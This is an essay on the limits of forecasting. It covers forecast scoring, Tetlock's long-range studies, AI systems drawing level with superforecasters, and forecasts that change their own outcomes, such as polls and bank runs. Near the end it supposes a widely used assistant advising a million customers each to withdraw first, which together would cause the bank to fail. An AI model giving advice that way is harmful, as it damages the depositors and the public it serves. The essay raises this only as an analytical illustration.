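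Sivak and colleagues estimated a limit on prediction using human reproduction, which we already know to be partly random. A couple who want a baby may conceive in the first month or the third year, some pregnancies end in miscarriage, and contraception sometimes fails. The researchers simulated a population in which births depended only on these accidents and on people's age, partnership and intentions. A forecaster who knew everything except the accidents would score between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the sample and on how many births resulted from failed contraception.

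The best real scores are well below that. The gap could reflect missing information or other kinds of chance, such as whom people happen to meet. Sivak and colleagues also admit that genes or the environment may explain some of the variation they treat as random. But predicting that variation would require data on individual cells and monthly cycles, which will probably never be available, so the biological part of the limit looks real for practical purposes.

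Researchers could also test whether small accidents grow, as meteorologists do with small errors in wind measurements. In the two-song model, if the first listener chooses A, its expected final share rises from one half to two thirds. If her choice depended on whether her phone rang during the chorus, a forecaster would have to predict the phone call too. Music Lab suggests that real markets amplify early choices in this way, but nobody has measured how often those choices depend on such trivial events.

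### Known risks behind a low score

Suppose half of the families in a city have a 2% chance of eviction, the other half have a 10% chance, and nothing more could be known about either group. The average chance is 6%. The variance of the risks is 0.04², or 0.0016, and the variance of the outcome is 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.056. The best possible R² is the ratio of the two, about 0.03. A forecaster who knew every family's risk would therefore score even lower than the R² for evictions in the Fragile Families Challenge, despite knowing which families were five times as likely as the others to lose their homes.

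A low R² is therefore a poor excuse for someone who increases another person's risk. These statistics show who is at risk, but they don't measure how much a particular act adds to that risk, which is often easier to know. The hospital scheduling system can't predict whether its patient would have got the job, but it can predict that he is much less likely to be hired if he misses the interview.

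## Forecasts of world events by people and AI systems

Researchers can't rerun elections and wars, but they can collect forecasts of them and score those forecasts against the outcomes. Such records go back to the 1980s and show how human accuracy falls as people forecast further ahead. In 2026 AI systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, but almost all the evidence comes from questions that resolved within months.

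### Scoring a probability

Most studies use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose she gives a 90% chance that a government will fall by December. If it falls, she scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If it survives, she scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

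The Brier score, where lower is better, gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, while one who says 100% will average 0.30. If nothing more can be known about such events, no forecaster can expect to average below 0.21 on them.

A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some events are easy to predict. If one country in ten changes its borders over some period, a person who gives every country a 10% chance will score 0.09 without knowing anything about individual countries. Dividing a forecaster's score by this baseline and subtracting the result from 1 gives R², which researchers also use to measure predictions of hit songs and school grades.

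### Experts, superforecasters and lead time

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s, mostly for events one to five years away. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reviews that project's findings. Experts struggled to beat forecasters from other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation from past frequencies when forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic conditions. Accuracy fell with lead time, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the topic. The experts did better than chance, although journalists often reported that they did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The project provided no evidence about forecasts beyond five years, although people often cite it as proof that these are futile.

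Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later led the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies. The project picked out the people with the best records and called them superforecasters. A 2015 study by Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Skill therefore extended their range by about eight months. Their accuracy still declined with lead time, but from a higher starting level.

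### Bombs and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few questions that looked much further ahead, in 1988 and 1997, and the last of them could not be scored until 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They judged how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes to national borders, through secession, war or negotiation.

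Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, but often enough to make forecasting them a real test. They thought it far-fetched that anyone could name the American president 25 years in advance.

The table gives average Brier scores. The baseline is the score for assigning every case the same probability, equal to the frequency with which such events turned out to happen. Nobody could have known that frequency at the time.

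| Lead time | Nuclear: baseline | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: experts | Borders: baseline | Borders: all forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

All the scores get worse with time, partly because more happens in 25 years than in five. Comparing them with the baseline corrects for this. On nuclear weapons, the experts' R² works out at about 0.7 after ten years and 0.5 after 25. On borders, R² is about a third at five and ten years and about 0.1 at 25. Specialists did no better than anyone else there.

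In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the same researchers used a measure that doesn't depend on how common the events are. It is the chance that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen event that happened as more likely than one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Between five-year and 25-year forecasts, the score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 for the nuclear experts, but from 0.86 to 0.75 for forecasts of border changes.

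The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the difference to what he calls causal regularity. Building a bomb requires a few well-understood things, including money, engineers and a government that thinks the weapon is worth the sanctions. Borders change for many unrelated reasons, so knowing why one country broke up doesn't help much in predicting the next breakup. Treisman adds that long-range forecasts can even be easier than short-range ones, and gives the example of economic development making a country more democratic. Such a trend can be too slow to show in any one year but clear over decades.

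Tetlock and colleagues also extended the curves beyond their data and estimate that, after a little more than 50 years, forecasts of border changes would be no better than always saying 50%. Always saying 50% is very easy to beat when events are rare. By 25 years, forecasters had already lost most of their advantage over predicting the ordinary frequency of border changes, so the predictability horizon probably comes much sooner than 50 years.

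The study was small, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They also had to choose between 0% and 10% for unlikely events, so 65% of their answers were 0%. Tetlock and colleagues themselves call the questions easy and the period calm.

### When nothing happens for a long time

In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the non-experts gave 18%. No one did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have looked much worse, with an average score of 0.85 to the non-experts' 0.73 (lower is better). Forecasters who dismiss a rare disaster will usually have an excellent record until it occurs, so we can't tell from that record whether they judged the risk well or were lucky.

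Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long period. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The forecasters in Tetlock's study tended to underestimate how much risk accumulates. Those who put the risk at 10% or more for the first five years usually raised it too little for the longer periods.

### Parity on ForecastBench

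The best-known comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works. Each round has 500 questions of two kinds. A computer generates dataset questions from published statistics, such as whether a share price or the number of conflict deaths in a country will have risen by a given date. Market questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and more often concern one-off events. Dataset questions suit AI systems, which can quickly look up a long series of figures and work out how often it rises.

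The best models' Brier score improved from 0.117 to 0.102 between late 2024 and late 2025, which left them 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated this trend and expected the models to draw level in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the startup Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

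Forecasters whose results are statistically indistinguishable may still differ in accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The figure is 14 to 16% for the other two companies' systems, so a real difference that the test was too small to detect is more plausible for them. The institute says that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

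The human forecasts are also old, since the superforecasters last took part in July 2024. The latest models have answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts every score for question difficulty, and it warns that this comparison grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early October. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that another single round would help only temporarily, because the new human forecasts would age too while the AI systems kept improving. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters.

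The comparison also favours the people because it sets a single model against the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed this out. The advantage is smaller against Cassi's system, which already combines several models.

### The price in the question

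On market questions, ForecastBench gives every forecaster the market's estimate, recorded ten days before forecasts are due. A forecaster who just repeats that estimate will do quite well. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) asked how many forecasters added anything to the market's estimate.

Of 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. Simple models that weren't given the market price scored 51.5 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. They scored 68.1 when given the price, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

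Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were given, but the test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which reflected ten more days of news. The comparison is therefore slightly harsher than that description suggests. About a quarter of the systems on the public leaderboard scored higher than copying the older price would have, though some may have been lucky.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to clearly beating the market. Each would pass an ordinary significance test if tested alone, but with so many forecasters, chance could produce about two such results. Dominus argues that testing these two alone is fair because other people had already singled them out. The argument is good for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited for their earlier records, but weaker for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it had topped the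 same leaderboard.

Vaticinus Research reaches a similar conclusion in a less careful, unreviewed preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It claims that LLMs still add almost no information to the market price after two years of larger models, and that superforecasters add much more.

Good Judgment gives an example of how forecasters might improve on market prices. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung to imply a higher chance that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. An AI system that follows market prices would have changed its forecast.

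Some evidence on the other side comes from people who bet real money. One of the founders of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million, about 55,000 times as much, in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A gambler who keeps betting at fair odds until she either loses everything or reaches that sum has about a one in 55,000 chance of reaching it. Millions of Americans use prediction markets (Hürriyet Daily News, *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026), so a few might get there by luck. A system that spread its money across hundreds of small bets would be much less likely to get there by luck. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) suggests that these profits owe a lot to speed. Plenty of people can find a mispriced bet if they spend several hours on it, but an AI system can check hundreds of markets every week. Finding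 neglected errors this way takes skill, but it doesn't require seeing further ahead than people do.

### Professionals against bots

A Metaculus tournament in spring 2026 avoided some of these problems because people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same season. Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best of 173 bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each group's answers into a team forecast and scored the bots' team against the professionals'. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

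The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 a year earlier. The professionals were still ahead, but by so little that chance could explain it. They did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they tended to win by larger margins.

Nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot in the individual rankings, which add up points over all the questions and so penalize forecasters who skip some. One of Preseen's bots answered only 71 questions but had a higher average than six of the professionals.

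Bots then won a more public contest, the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition of about fifty questions that anyone can enter. People took the top two places in spring 2026, but AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer cup, which ended on 5 September. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. Jeffrey Liang, an amateur, built the winning bot in under 150 hours and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

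A result like that on fifty questions depends a lot on luck, and the people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The spring comparison between teams is better evidence, and it shows that the gap is closing quickly but not that AI has taken the lead.

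### Are people already near the limit?

These results can test a prediction that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Astral Codex Ten quotes them as saying that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that forecasts of such events have a large amount of unavoidable error, and that people are already close to that minimum.

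The prediction that AI will never pull ahead has held so far. The fairest test, between two teams, ended almost level. None of the headline scores covers geopolitics alone, and Astral Codex Ten's guess is that bots are very slightly better at finance and people very slightly better at everything else. But the prediction looks less safe than it did in 2025, when AI was still well behind, because it could not really be tested until AI caught up.

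We would expect AI systems and people to forecast equally well in 2026 whether or not Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Take 100 events to which both give a 70% chance, and suppose that 70 of them happen. Both will score 0.21. If nothing more could be known about these events, 0.21 is the best possible score, and AI systems will not improve on it. But suppose that better research would show that two thirds of the events have a 95% chance and the rest a 20% chance. The average is still 70%, but someone who knew which events were which would score about 0.085. Today's scores are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case we are in.

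More time will help show whether AI systems and superforecasters share a ceiling on accuracy. If AI systems keep improving at the rate they did up to late 2025, in another year the best of them will be about as far ahead of the superforecasters as they were behind them then. If there is a shared ceiling, they will barely improve. Astral Codex Ten expects a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive one within two. But a pause in progress might have other causes. About half of ForecastBench's market questions already have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room to improve. Human professionals also use AI for research, so their scores may rise along with those of AI systems.

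Combining forecasts is another way to test whether forecasters have reached the limit of prediction. If a forecast already used everything knowable, combining it with another could not make it more accurate on average. So if the average of a superforecaster team's forecasts and an AI system's is reliably more accurate than either, neither has reached the limit. In Tetlock's long-range study, average forecasts were more accurate than most of the individuals who contributed to them, and the gain was largest at 25 years. Single experts had therefore not reached the limit, but Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about teams.

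### Which data would show a longer horizon

The most useful data would show accuracy at different lead times. Superforecasters and successive AI systems would answer the same questions on the same day, about events a week, three months, a year and five years away, and researchers would compare each group's accuracy with that of simply predicting the base rate. If people and AI systems face the same limit, their accuracy should fall along nearly the same curve and reach that of the base rate at the same lead time, even for newer models. If AI is about to pass people, each new generation should stay accurate at longer lead times. A system might then do as well at 600 days as superforecasters do at 300, just as superforecasters once did as well at 300 days as ordinary forecasters did at 60.

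A better average score would not show that AI can predict further ahead than people, because AI might forecast next month's events more accurately by using more news and still forecast next year's no better. AI weather models have so far made this limited kind of progress.

Existing tests can't show whether people or AI systems are better at forecasting years ahead. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all resolved between January and May 2026, and the Metaculus Cup covers four months. ForecastBench asks for forecasts further ahead, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) noted in April that few questions had resolved and that most of those had the shortest lead times. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the AI company Mantic, thinks that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough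 to check.

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, found that many past long-range forecasts were too vague to score or depended on figures that nobody reliably recorded later, which makes them poor evidence of how well people predict. Researchers can also test an AI system by asking it about past events while giving it only the information available at the time. But if the system's training data runs past that date, the data may include the outcome, and a correct answer would then be weak evidence of forecasting skill.

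The usual forecasting methods may not work for some subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when the rate of change keeps rising.

For questions of responsibility, the most important gap is in forecasting what an action would change. A minister deciding whether to lift sanctions needs to know how lifting them would change the risk of war. According to the same article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change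 one decision and play it many times to see how much that decision altered the odds. Skill at the game may not carry over to real politics.

Even a 25-year forecast is sometimes accurate enough to matter. Tetlock's nuclear experts gave North Korea an average 72% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years, and it tested its first bomb in 2006. They gave Iran a 52% chance, and it had not declared itself a nuclear power by 2022, perhaps partly because governments worried about the same outcome and acted to prevent it. A company that sold North Korea enrichment equipment in 1997 could not have known when the first test would happen, but would have had little excuse for being surprised by it.

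## Published forecasts that change the outcome

An election poll can change the result it predicts, just as fears of an Iranian bomb may have helped to prevent one. When newspapers report that a candidate is ahead, some of her supporters may not bother to vote, and some undecided voters may want to join the winning side. The pollster therefore has to account for the effect of publishing her prediction. In 1954 two papers showed that a public forecast can be correct despite this effect. But the same mathematics allows several forecasts to be correct if published, and the forecaster then has some influence over which one comes true.

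### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton named the best-known version of this problem in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is an invented bank in 1932 that is sound until a false rumour of insolvency starts a rush of withdrawals and ruins it. A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

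Merton was mainly interested in racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of them without jobs, so they took the work employers offered during strikes. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers.

A self-defeating prophecy is a forecast that helps prevent the outcome it predicts. If the radio warns that a motorway will be jammed, enough drivers may take another road that the motorway stays clear.

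Twenty years before Merton's article, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that self-defeating forecasts made accurate economic forecasting impossible in general. He used the example of Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes travels to Dover, Moriarty will catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all, and the reasoning never ends. A pollster seems to face the same regress. If she corrects her forecast to allow for voters' reactions, they will react to the corrected forecast, which will need correcting too.

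### A forecast that allows for its own effect

The regress does less damage if each correction is smaller than the one before. Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if the published forecast were a tie. For every percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50%, complacency among her supporters costs her 0.3 of a point. If p is the published forecast and v is the share she receives, both written as fractions, then

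v(p) = 0.52 − 0.3(p − 0.5).

If the pollster publishes 0.52, the candidate gets 0.514. Publishing 0.514 would give her 0.5158, and publishing 0.5158 would give her about 0.5153. Each correction is three tenths the size of the last, so the forecasts converge. To find the limit, set v(p) = 0.67 − 0.3p equal to p, which gives p ≈ 0.5154. If the pollster announces 51.54%, the candidate will get about 51.54% after voters react. A forecast that comes true after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point.

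The American social scientist Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about markets in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), proved that a fixed point exists under much more general conditions. The outcome has to stay within fixed bounds, as a vote share does, and people's reactions have to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

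For a single number, the proof is short and uses a graph with the published forecast on the horizontal axis, the resulting vote share on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The reaction curve can't be below the diagonal at a forecast of 0 or above it at a forecast of 1, because a vote share can't be less than 0 or more than 1. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem, a result in topology, extends this to several numbers at once, such as the vote shares of four parties.

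The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the fixed point. Suppose the candidate lost 1.5 points, instead of 0.3, for every point the forecast put her above 50%. A forecast of 52% would then cause her to lose with 49%. Publishing 49% would give her 53.5%, publishing 53.5% would give her 46.75%, and the corrections would keep growing. A correct forecast still exists, at 50.8%, but the pollster won't reach it by publishing the result of the last forecast each time. With enough attempts, the pollster could reach it by moving only halfway from each forecast to its result.

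The pollster would have to know how voters react, including how far they believe her, to calculate the fixed point directly. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, considers this requirement so demanding that forecasters may never discover the correct forecast even where one exists. This seems too pessimistic for an ordinary poll. Suppose the pollster thinks each point of good news lowers the candidate's share by 0.1 points, when the true figure is 0.3. She will announce 51.8% and the candidate will get 51.5%. Her error is about a tenth of the usual three-point margin of error in a survey of 1,000 people. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty is making a correct private forecast, and they are right when voters react this mildly.

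### Three correct forecasts, or none

Depositors in a nervous bank react much more strongly. Suppose each of them has a personal threshold and will withdraw her money if she expects more than that share of the others to do so. A few people panic at the first bad news, a few never do, and most have thresholds near one half. If everyone believes a published forecast that a share p will withdraw, the share that actually withdraws might be

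w(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

This curve meets the diagonal at three points, so a forecast that 0%, 50% or 100% of depositors will withdraw is correct. The 50% forecast is unstable. If the forecaster predicts that 60% will withdraw, 65% do. If her next bulletin reports 65%, about 72% withdraw, and so on until the bank is empty. If she starts at 40%, withdrawals dwindle to nothing.

A curve like this can have several fixed points only if it is steeper than the diagonal somewhere, so that adding one point to the forecast adds more than one point to the result. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam, "hermits". In his model of a group made up only of trackers, any forecast comes true if everyone believes it, so the forecaster's difficulty is being believed. If she announces that seven eighths of the group will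 cooperate, knowing that her announcement will lead only seven sixteenths to do so, her public forecast will be wrong, though she could privately predict the correct figure.

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Suppose a school gives a tutor to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%, and that among otherwise similar students, 80% graduate with a tutor and 40% without one. Any forecast below 50% gets these students tutors, so 80% graduate and the forecast is too low. Any forecast of 50% or more leaves them without tutors, so 40% graduate and the forecast is too high. The theorem doesn't apply because the outcome jumps at the threshold, as it would for a person determined to defy any prediction about her. Such thresholds are common. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to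 students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level.

### Objections to the proof

Critics of the 1954 proofs have attacked both the use of the theorem and its assumptions. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), whose subtitle calls it a refutation, argues that Simon's real burden of proof isn't mathematical. The theorem assumes that people's reactions form a continuous curve, and mathematics can't show whether they do. The article also objects to treating such reactions as an odd disturbance in social science, because people's access to knowledge about their own society is a normal part of social life.

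The criticism is fair about what a theorem can do, but it doesn't refute the conditional claim Simon needed. Morgenstern's regress was supposed to show that a public forecast must always fail, and one coherent counterexample is enough to disprove that. The criticism is stronger against using the proof in practice. Voters may react to who published a poll, or to the news that the pollster adjusted it, in which case no single curve links the published number to the result.

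Another critic objected that votes come in whole numbers, so the true curve relating the forecast to the result is a staircase. This matters in a committee of three but hardly at all in an electorate of ten million. If the staircase stays within one vote of a smooth curve, a forecast at the smooth curve's fixed point will be wrong by at most one vote. The critic also said that people knew without a theorem that published election forecasts are sometimes right, which is hard to dispute.

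Correct public forecasts are harder to make for markets. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Using more data could cause trouble because some of it, such as today's prices, changes as soon as traders believe the forecast. A pollster avoids this problem because her interviews are over before she publishes.

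### Accuracy without a fixed point

Machine learning researchers call a forecast that affects its own outcome a performative prediction. Perdomo claims that a forecaster can always find accurate performative predictions efficiently, however people react to them. His claim doesn't require knowing the reaction curve or assuming that it is continuous, but it uses a weaker standard of accuracy than Simon's and allows the forecaster to choose at random between several numbers.

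The standard comes from calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she rates at 70% happen 70% of the time. Perdomo asks for this within many groups at once. Let x stand for what the forecaster knows about a person, p for the forecast and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A test c(x, p) gives more or less weight to different people and forecasts, for example by counting only women under 30. The forecaster passes if the average of

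c(x, p) × (y − p)

is close to zero for every test on a list chosen in advance.

The method comes from a game against an opponent who sees each forecast before deciding what will happen. The forecaster can still keep her average errors small by looking for a number at which her past errors balance. If events she rated near 60% have happened more often than that, and events she rated near 70% less often, she picks a number in between. The opponent can make any single forecast wrong but can't keep pushing her average error in the same direction. Since the method works against this opponent, it also works when the public merely reacts to forecasts. Perdomo runs it for n rounds, saves the forecasting rule from each round, and then makes every new forecast with a saved rule picked at random.

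The guarantee holds only if new people keep coming from the same population, their reactions keep following the same pattern, and one person's forecast doesn't affect another person's outcome. The forecaster also needs many rounds, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds. With a single test and 95% confidence, Perdomo's formula limits the average error to about 0.008 after a million rounds and 0.08 after ten thousand. After a hundred rounds the limit is about 0.8, which is useless for a vote share. The formula gives a worst case, and real errors may be much smaller. Still, the result is much more useful for a hospital that scores thousands of patients than for forecasting a national election held every four years.

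At the school, the forecaster could satisfy this standard by telling a random quarter of the students that their chance of graduating is 49.9% and the rest that it is 50%. The quarter get tutors and 80% of them graduate, while 40% of the others do. Overall, half graduate, almost exactly as forecast. A test that compared the two groups would show that both forecasts were wrong. But the method Perdomo uses to illustrate his result works only for tests that are continuous in the forecast, and these can't treat 49.9% and 50% very differently.

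Perdomo stresses that such forecasts may be undesirable. He describes an event whose chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a slightly higher number is calibrated by his standard. Her forecasts are also what he calls performatively stable, meaning that no other rule would have done better on the outcomes they produced. But her average squared error is 0.25, the largest that any fixed forecast could give in this example. If she always said 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and her error would be 0.01.

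Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster of such events has to steer them as well as describe them. Accuracy doesn't determine which outcome to steer toward. In his example, always saying 100% gives the same error of 0.01, and the event then happens 99% of the time. If the event is a borrower defaulting, rewarding a system only for accuracy doesn't favor a world where almost nobody defaults over one where almost everybody does. At the school, the accurate forecasts left three quarters of the students without a tutor. A false forecast of 40% for everyone would have got them all tutors, and 80% would have graduated.

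### How much polls move voters

How often real forecasts create such choices depends on how strongly people react to them. In elections, the measured effects are usually modest, and researchers still disagree about their direction. Andrew Skalaban used statistical models of the 1980 American presidential election to separate the influence of polls from voters' other political biases. He found that Ronald Reagan's good polls won him extra support, mostly among people with the weakest opinions, and he described this bandwagon effect as modest but large enough to deserve attention.

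An experiment can isolate the effect better. In a survey experiment on a national sample of Americans, Besco (2016) found that party supporters were less likely to back a candidate who was well behind in the polls. The effect was stronger among people who often discussed their vote with others. But some voters move towards the losing party. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute bandwagon voting to quick rules of thumb and this "underdog" voting to a concern for fairness. In a real electorate, the two presumably partly cancel out.

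British general elections before the First World War offer a natural experiment because districts voted on different days, and voters in the later districts knew the early results. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* examines these elections and notes that it is still disputed whether front-runners usually gain or lose support, and that the answer may vary by country.

Experiments probably understate how much beliefs can affect outcomes, because participants don't always believe what researchers tell them. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) cites a caffeine study in which a third of the people who were given a dummy dose, and told it was one, thought they had received caffeine. A trusted expert's confidence can have a much larger effect. Surgeons once reported impressive success with a new operation for the chest pain of angina, until trials of sham surgery showed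 that the operation had no physical effect.

Even so, the effect on voters is modest, so the reaction curve in an ordinary election is unlikely to be steeper than the diagonal, as it would have to be for two or more forecasts to be correct. Polls can still change who wins a close race. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins favour him, a chance of about one in a thousand. But if an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him, which reverses the odds.

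The analyst's forecast was wrong when she made it, but publishing it will almost certainly make it come true. Forecasters with a large audience can therefore have a better record than their foresight deserves, while those whose warnings lead people to prevent disasters have a worse one. Kopec shows that publishing a forecast can also make its success weaker evidence for the theory behind it. In an example with three voters, a candidate's victory favours the theory by three to one if the forecast stayed secret, but by only two to one if the announcement won over one of the voters. If the announcement affects the voters differently, the victory can even count against the theory.

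### Choosing among true forecasts

If every depositor in the bank example believes the regulator, she can choose among three forecasts, each of which would come true if she announced it. If she announces that everybody will withdraw, the bank will fail. She can't excuse herself by saying that she only reported what was going to happen, because a forecast that nobody would withdraw would also have come true.

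Reflexivity can even extend the regulator's foresight. An outsider who sees that about half the depositors may withdraw can't predict the outcome, because a small rumour in either direction would decide it. The regulator can predict it because her announcement decides it. Palacio-Vera finds the same in groups of trackers, where a public forecast can be correct even though no one could have made a correct private one. The regulator's responsibility therefore grows, both because she foresees an outcome that nobody else could and because she could have foreseen a better one by announcing it.

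A forecaster can influence whether a bank run happens only if depositors believe her. A blogger with forty readers who predicts a run doesn't have that influence. A reassuring forecast must also be one that would hold up over time. If the bank has lost its depositors' money, calm today may only mean that more of them are still inside when it fails, and a regulator who promises them safety is deceiving them. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, since it leaves depositors with whatever they already expected.

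An AI system could be in the regulator's position without publishing anything. If a million customers of the same bank privately ask one widely used assistant whether to move their savings, its answers together have the effect of a public forecast. Advice from a thousand human advisers with different opinions would partly cancel out, and no single adviser could start or stop a run. The assistant might correctly predict that most customers will leave, and advise each of them to leave first. That could be good advice for any one customer, but the withdrawals it prompted would cause the bank to fail.

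## A person who learns what she is predicted to do

A pollster can sometimes allow for how voters will react to a forecast, because a vote share can take any value between 0 and 100%. A single voter in a referendum can only vote yes or no. If she has resolved to do the opposite of whatever anyone says she will do, any forecast she hears of her vote will be wrong, however much the forecaster knows about her and even if the laws of nature fix everything she does. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. It sets only a narrow limit on foresight, because people seldom hear forecasts of their own choices and seldom care enough to defy them.

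### The chooser who works out the prediction

The best-known version is in Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He calls a person contrapredictive if she cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about the merits of her options. If she has two options, she can toss a coin, and the predictor will be right half the time. But if she knows everything the predictor knows and can calculate as well as he can, she can work out his prediction and do something else, so he is never right.

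Scriven's proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will choose A. She has the same information, so she reaches the same conclusion and chooses B, and the information has implied something false. It must therefore imply either a falsehood about her choice or nothing at all. Scriven thinks this goes further than the familiar point that announcing a forecast can spoil it, because a forecaster can keep an ordinary prediction secret, whereas here no true prediction exists to keep secret. Statistical forecasts don't escape either. If he predicts that she will pick from the first half of a list r% of the time, she can do so (100 − r)% of the time. (At 50% this recipe would make his forecast come true, but she could choose some other proportion.)

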